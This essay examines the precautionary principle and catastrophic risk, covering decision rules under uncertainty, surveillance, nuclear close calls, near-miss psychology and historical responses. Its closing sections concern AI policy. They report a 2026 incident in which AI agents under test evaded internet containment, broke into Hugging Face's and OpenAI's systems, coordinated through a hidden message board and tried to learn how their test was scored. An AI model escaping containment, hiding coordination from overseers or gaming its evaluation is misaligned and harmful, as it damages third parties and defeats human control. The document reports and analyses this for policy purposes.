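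*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) shows that the contradiction remains even if people cannot compare every pair of probabilities or values. The contradiction requires only one pair of options in which the riskier one is acceptable, and an option can be acceptable without being better than the alternative or exactly as good.

To keep the rule, a defender therefore has to say that no benefit could justify a large enough increase in the chance of catastrophe. How hard that is to accept depends on how large the increase must be. If a rise from 1% to 5% is enough, the rule would forbid the fast programme even if it were certain to end all disease unless it caused a catastrophe. If only a rise from 1% to 50% is enough, many people would accept the rule, but it would hardly ever apply. Neither result affects the Rio version, because it doesn't rank options.

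Stewart suggests combining precaution with ordinary calculation in two steps, an approach that goes back to the philosopher Isaac Levi. People first keep only the options that are best on at least one credible probability. From these, they choose the option that does best on the probability least favourable to it. The method could apply, for example, when experts disagree about whether an untested technology has a 1% or a 10% chance of being dangerous.

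| | Value if it is safe | Value if it is dangerous | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it now | +100 | −1,000 | 89 | −10 |
| Test it first | +60 | −100 | 58 | 44 |
| Ban it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone using maximin would ban the technology. Stewart's method eliminates the ban at the first step because it isn't the best option at either probability. Testing then wins because its lower expected value across the two probabilities is 44, compared with −10 for immediate use. But if some experts made a credible case for 40%, the ban would be the best option at that figure and would win the second step too. The method therefore depends on deciding which estimates are credible. The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors would have people reduce the chance of catastrophe before comparing benefits, so they would favour the ban even at 1%.

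Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes giving bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. For example, a policy with a 99% chance of a benefit worth 15 and a 1% chance of a disaster worth −1,000 would have an expected value of about +5. One of Buchak's formulas for a cautious person weights the good outcome by the square of its probability, about 98%, and the disaster by the remaining 2%. The policy's value falls to about −5, so the cautious person would reject it, but they would accept it if the benefit were worth more than about 20.

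Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, including future generations, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Unlike maximin, her method takes the downsides of precaution into account, but it needs probabilities. In *Philosophical Foundations for Worst-Case Arguments* (2023), she argues that this kind of caution is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

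### The price of precaution

If a possible catastrophe is bad enough, it is hard to see when people should stop spending money to prevent it. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that existential risks could therefore take up the resources needed for every other project. Someone could always spend more on studying a threat to humanity, and any cost seems small compared with the loss of everything. Humanity might then have to give up clean water programmes and working hospitals to prepare for a migration to the stars, in case an asteroid hits the Earth.

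Munthe calls what people give up the *price of precaution*, which includes money, any dangers that the precautions create, and the benefits people lose while they wait. He suggests two ways to limit it. One is to identify an option that is "good enough" by some fixed standard, beyond which further spending becomes much harder to justify, though he admits that nobody has worked out the standard. The other, which he slightly prefers, is the practical step of having a government decide in advance when the effort will end, even if the stopping point is somewhat arbitrary. He reasons that people are reluctant to start a vague and endless project, and reluctant to stop once they have started.

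Spending also has a less arbitrary limit if each extra dollar does less good than the last. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on a danger cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and each further billion achieves half as much as the one before. A government that counts only the 8 billion people now alive and will pay $7 million per life should stop after $16 billion. At the same price per life, a government that counts 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times as many, should stop after $37 billion, which is little more than twice as much.

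If returns diminished more slowly, a government would spend far more. Munthe could reply that nobody knows how effective the next billion will be, which is often true of a danger with no precedent. Still, even a government that cared only about human survival would not spend everything on one danger, because a country that closed its hospitals to pay for asteroid defence would be very vulnerable to a pandemic.

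### Surveillance against an invention nobody has made

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a drastic precaution, constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that almost inevitably destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. A few people would probably have used it to destroy cities, and no police force could have stopped them all.

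Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will at some point be very likely to be devastated unless it becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. He defines devastation as any harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

Nobody has drawn a black ball yet. If people have made 1,000 major inventions, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance that a given invention is a black ball. At that rate, the next 1,000 inventions would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The record so far is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, but equally compatible with an urn that has no black balls.

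Bostrom describes an extreme safeguard, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, computers look for signs that someone is building a weapon, and officers intervene when the computers find any. He thinks it might be justified if a black ball appeared and nothing milder would work, but he doesn't recommend building it now.

Critics object that a system like this could itself cause an existential catastrophe. A government that can watch everyone can find its opponents before they organise, so a tyranny that took over the system might never fall. In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. Cremer and Kemp, who criticise the "techno-utopian approach", also worry that fear of extinction could be used to justify dangerous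 emergency powers.

Whether constant surveillance is a justified precaution against extinction depends on how the risk of extinction compares with the risk of tyranny. Imagine that surveillance would cut the chance of extinction this century from 5% to 2%, but had a 4% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny. If the tyranny would be as bad as extinction, surveillance would raise the total risk from 5% to about 6%. If it would destroy only half the value of humanity's future, the expected loss would fall from 5% to about 4% of that value, before counting the harm of living under surveillance. None of these numbers has a reliable source, so someone who prefers surveillance is relying on guesses about politics as well as technology.

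Governments have used precautionary reasoning to justify drastic action. In 2001 the US vice president, Dick Cheney, reportedly argued that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Sunstein noted that this resembled the precautionary principle that environmentalists favoured. The next year President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof of the threat from Iraq, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 people.

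Defenders of precaution can reply that these leaders applied it to only one side of the decision. Steel's version of the principle requires that the cure not be worse than the disease, so a war or a surveillance system must be judged by the same standard as the threat. Bostrom also considers narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else, so that nobody needs their own machine. These would protect against fewer inventions, but they would give a future tyrant far fewer means of control.

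A government could also set an end date for its emergency powers, as Munthe recommends for precautions in general. That works only if the people holding the powers give them up then, and mass surveillance would make it easier for them to refuse.

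## Close calls, first incidents and action before a disaster

A *close call* is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. It can give governments evidence beyond theory that the danger is real and that something prevented the disaster, although it isn't a precedent.

### What a close call shows

Suppose a chemical plant has had five fires in 40 years, and each time the sprinklers put the fire out before it reached the gas tanks. This record is worrying evidence about how often fires start, but reassuring evidence about the sprinklers. Sprinklers that fail half the time would have about a 3% chance of putting out all five fires, while sprinklers that fail one time in 20 would have about a 77% chance. Five successes are therefore about 25 times as likely with the more reliable sprinklers.

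Suppose fires start on average either once in 50 years or once in eight years, and that every combination of fire rate and sprinkler quality was initially equally likely. The table shows how the estimated risk of an explosion depends on what someone knows about the 40 years.

| What someone knows | Estimated yearly chance of an explosion |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the plant's record | 2.0% |
| No explosion | 0.7% |
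| No explosion and no fires | 0.6% |
| No explosion, but five fires | 0.8% |

Someone who knew only that the plant had never exploded should become slightly more worried on hearing about the fires, because the good news about the sprinklers nearly cancels the bad news that fires start. But if everyone already knew that the sprinklers fail one time in 20, the fires would nearly double the estimated risk of an explosion, from 0.34% to 0.62%, because there would be nothing left to learn about the sprinklers.

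The figure of 25 to 1 also depends on the same barrier having held every time. If sprinklers stopped one fire, rain stopped another and a passing guard noticed a third, no barrier has a record of five successes, and the plant may just have been lucky.

### The nuclear alerts

In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Lewis, Williams and colleagues list 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they think nuclear weapons were nearly used. Several began with false alarms from warning systems. In November 1979 a training tape caused American warning computers to show a Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused another false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong. In 1995 Russian forces mistook a research rocket launched from Norway for a possible attack.

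Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying their instructions. In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that the people in charge were careful, with rare exceptions, and that the incidents did not come very close to nuclear war.

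Counting incidents is unlikely to settle the dispute, because the count makes surprisingly little difference to the estimated risk. If 13 alerts have passed without a nuclear attack, the rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 15 chance of leading to an attack. Thirteen alerts in 81 years is about one every six years, so the yearly risk is about 1.1%. With only three genuine alerts it would be 0.7%, and with 60 it would be 1.2%. The estimate changes so little because each additional alert that passed without an attack raises the estimated frequency of alerts but is also evidence that the barriers to an attack work.

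How close each incident came to nuclear war matters more and is harder to establish. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compiled 60 incidents but declined to rate their closeness because experts disagree about it. In one incident, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces used depth charges to try to drive a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo. According to Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, it was one of four submarines that could launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow.

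In one account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky down, but the crew never came close to firing. If the first account is true, only one officer's refusal prevented the launch. That would be alarming even though the torpedo wasn't fired, because nobody can count on every submarine having an officer who would refuse.

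A danger can also have no known close calls. Bennett, who proposes using case studies to assess nuclear risks, considers three ways terrorists or other non-state groups might come to use a nuclear weapon, and finds no known close call for any of them. The absence of close calls is mildly reassuring if such plots would usually fail partway and be discovered, but much less so if the first plot anyone heard of would be a successful one.

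### Near misses that look like successes

People can learn from a close call. After the false alarm of 1979, the American military built a separate site for testing its warning software, so that a training exercise could not appear on the live system again. But people can also take a close call as proof that all is well. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses, in which chance helped to prevent a failure, than from failures.

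In one experiment, participants including students and people who worked for NASA judged a manager whose decisions about a space mission had led to success, failure or a near miss. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much more highly after either than after a failure, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

In another set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses lead people to take more risks. Participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might wreck it. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

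The participants felt safer, but mostly without lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. Lowering it could have been rational, since the fact that a barrier held is some evidence that it is strong. Feeling safer at the same stated odds is similar to the mistake of a gambler who knows the dice are fair but feels that a fourth bet is less risky after winning three.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people describe it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. People became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. If a storm brings down a tree beside your house, you can conclude that the house survives storms or that the tree could have hit it.

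Pieces of foam had broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank and hit the shuttle on many flights without causing an accident, and NASA managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, and all seven astronauts died during the return to Earth.

### Trial and error

NASA could investigate the loss of *Columbia* and change its procedures before the next flight. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies become safe in this way. In a letter dated 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that even a reactor accident did not justify banning every activity that might go wrong (Wildavsky 1979, *Trial Without Error*). First models are rarely reliable, he wrote, and people make later ones safer by finding the faults. He thought that requiring a guarantee against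 error before anyone tries something would rule out everything new, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts *anticipation*, or preventing dangers, with *resilience*, or coping with them once they appear. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, explains that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Otherwise, they were likely to spend money on the wrong danger and have less left for the one that arrived. Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" was that the parts of a system must face risks for the whole to stay safe. For instance, some restaurants must fail for a city's restaurants as a whole to improve.

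In 2002 Bostrom argued that people can't rely on learning from mistakes when they face existential risks, since nobody could learn from an error that ended humanity. He wanted people to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The rule of sacrifice assumes that the whole survives the failure of its parts, which isn't true in an existential catastrophe. Wildavsky had acknowledged something close to this. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) said that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky also recommended guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came.

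Wildavsky's case survives only as a warning about cost. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever happen, and ruling out each one is expensive. He also feared that heavy regulation would drive out all but large organisations, which might all make the same mistake. Bostrom's argument doesn't show which dangers are bad enough to need anticipation, and anyone who wants to ban something can claim that it is one of them.

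Short objects that Wildavsky gave too little credit to public monitoring, which is how people discovered many hazards. He also thinks Wildavsky neglected fairness, since the people who suffer from an error are often not the ones who benefit from the trial. His third objection is that damage to the natural world might become irreversible before anyone learned from it.

The dispute has carried over into AI. AEI (2024), a post published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used *Searching for Safety* to criticise SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. According to the post, the bill rested on the assumption that a government committee could choose the right safety measures in advance. That is a fair worry about detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months. It applies less to rules that make developers report what goes wrong,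 because people can learn by trial and error only if they hear about the errors.

### Asteroids, ozone and Chernobyl

Governments have sometimes acted before the harm they feared had happened. No asteroid is known to have destroyed a city, but by the early 1990s scientists had strong evidence that one had wiped out most of the dinosaurs. They could also count craters and calculate orbits. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. That month a committee of the US House of Representatives asked for a plan to find asteroids that might threaten Earth, and in 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years.

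NASA reached that goal a few years late and spent very little on it. In 2009 its budget for near-Earth objects was still only about $4 million a year. Spending then rose, especially after a small asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the orbit of a small asteroid in a test that cost about $325 million. Astronomers have still found fewer than half of the asteroids more than 140 metres wide, any of which could destroy a city.

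Governments faced a more expensive choice over the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based only on this predicted mechanism. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors.

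In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and nobody could identify a death it had caused. But the American government expected the cuts to cost the country about $20 billion and to bring benefits worth trillions, mainly by preventing skin cancer. It also helped that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had come to support international limits and was working on substitutes. Later agreements turned the cuts into a ban, and scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover by about the middle of this century.

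Soviet officials had warnings before the Chernobyl disaster but took most of their action after it. A reactor of the same design had partly melted near Leningrad in 1975. In 1983 engineers testing another in Lithuania found that lowering the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Officials knew about this fault but had not corrected it by April 1986, when it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

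Radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached Sweden two days later, which made the accident impossible to hide and turned it into a problem for other governments. Within five months they had agreed on two treaties, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on providing help. Soviet engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining reactors of the same type. In 1994 governments adopted a broader convention on nuclear safety. These measures cost far less than the accident, which Belarus estimated would cost that country alone $235 billion over 30 years. The steel shelter that now covers the ruined reactor cost about €1.5 billion.

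None of these cases shows that governments need mass deaths before they act. Visible evidence helped with asteroids and ozone, because impact scars on another planet and a hole in the ozone layer made known mechanisms hard to ignore. The low cost of acting also helped. Climate change had a known mechanism and decades of measurements, but cutting emissions costs far more than replacing CFCs, and governments have acted much more slowly.

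These examples are not a random sample, and late responses are also easy to find. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) describes several. The United States set up its first emergency team for computer security only after a student's program disabled about a tenth of the early internet in 1988. Scientists broadly agreed that it was too soon to edit the genes of human embryos, but China made the practice a crime only after a scientist announced in 2018 that gene-edited babies had been born. The commentary also describes a close call that served as a warning, since effective treaties on nuclear weapons came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

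### The evidence dilemma

AI policy has the same timing problem. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, AI may improve so quickly that society is unprepared or can no longer prevent the harm. One way to ease the dilemma is to agree in advance on what to do if tests show a particular danger. Another is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

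In 2024, researchers including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li called for AI policy based on scientific evidence. They wanted governments to consider *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. A rule against a model that only repeats information found in a library would have drawbacks and no benefit.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied that a high standard of evidence leads people to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that have happened before are easier to document than new ones, and AI companies control much of the information that would reveal a problem. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and oil companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that the first rules should therefore produce evidence, for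 example through incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protection.

The history of tobacco doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling, and Bommasani's group wanted more openness from developers too. The two sides largely agree about rules that produce information and impose little burden. Such rules also make a lack of reported incidents better evidence of safety. If nobody has to report incidents, that lack shows very little, because it is nearly as likely with dangerous systems as with safe ones. The dilemma remains for more burdensome measures, such as halting the development of more capable models, because people would have to decide on those before the reports had settled the matter.

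### The Hugging Face incident

The debate gained a real case in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI had been testing several models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face.

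OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis covers only the week from 7 to 13 July and focuses on how the AI agents worked together through a hidden message board. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed the same month that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

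The incident gives more reason to worry about a larger catastrophe than to feel reassured. It is direct proof that a leading company's containment can fail. Nobody is known to have died and the companies regained control, but that is little evidence of how well people would cope with a worse attack, because the agents were not trying to do widespread damage. In the chemical plant example, this would be like a fire that got past the sprinklers on a day when the gas tanks were empty.

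Some people predict that a warning event will bring regulation, others that people will misread it, and others that governments can act without one.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) provides good evidence that, before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This resembles the near misses that Dillon and Tinsley studied, although staff may have overlooked the signs rather than been reassured by them. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour.

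Few people dismissed the breach. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and paused more in September after another agent got past its internet restrictions. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate inquiries that showed growing concern in Washington about AI escaping human control. On 29 September an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

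The next day Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on the danger, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley suggested making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Although the senators agreed about what had happened, they disagreed about what to do because they were divided over whether slowing down would hand the lead in AI to China.

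Others doubt the motives of the companies that now ask for rules. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many people in the industry are sincere about safety. He also points out that the large American companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals, so strict rules might protect their business. That is a reason to examine who would benefit from each proposal, but it doesn't affect whether the models broke into Hugging Face.

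By early December, the warning had not led to a binding federal law. In September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, want to limit AI but will find it hard to do so, partly because Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back.

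*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll can't show how much of this was due to the breach, since some people also worry that data centres will raise their electricity bills. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

Less than five months had passed since the breach, too little time to say that the warning failed. The first treaties after Chernobyl took five months, the Montreal Protocol came more than two years after the report of the ozone hole, and NASA set its asteroid goal four years after the comet hit Jupiter.

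As predicted, governments have already acted without a warning event, at least on measures that place a light burden on developers. California and New York passed their assessment and reporting rules for frontier AI before OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Pausing the training of a leading model is a much heavier burden, and OpenAI did it only after that breach. No law required those pauses, so OpenAI could also decide when to end them.
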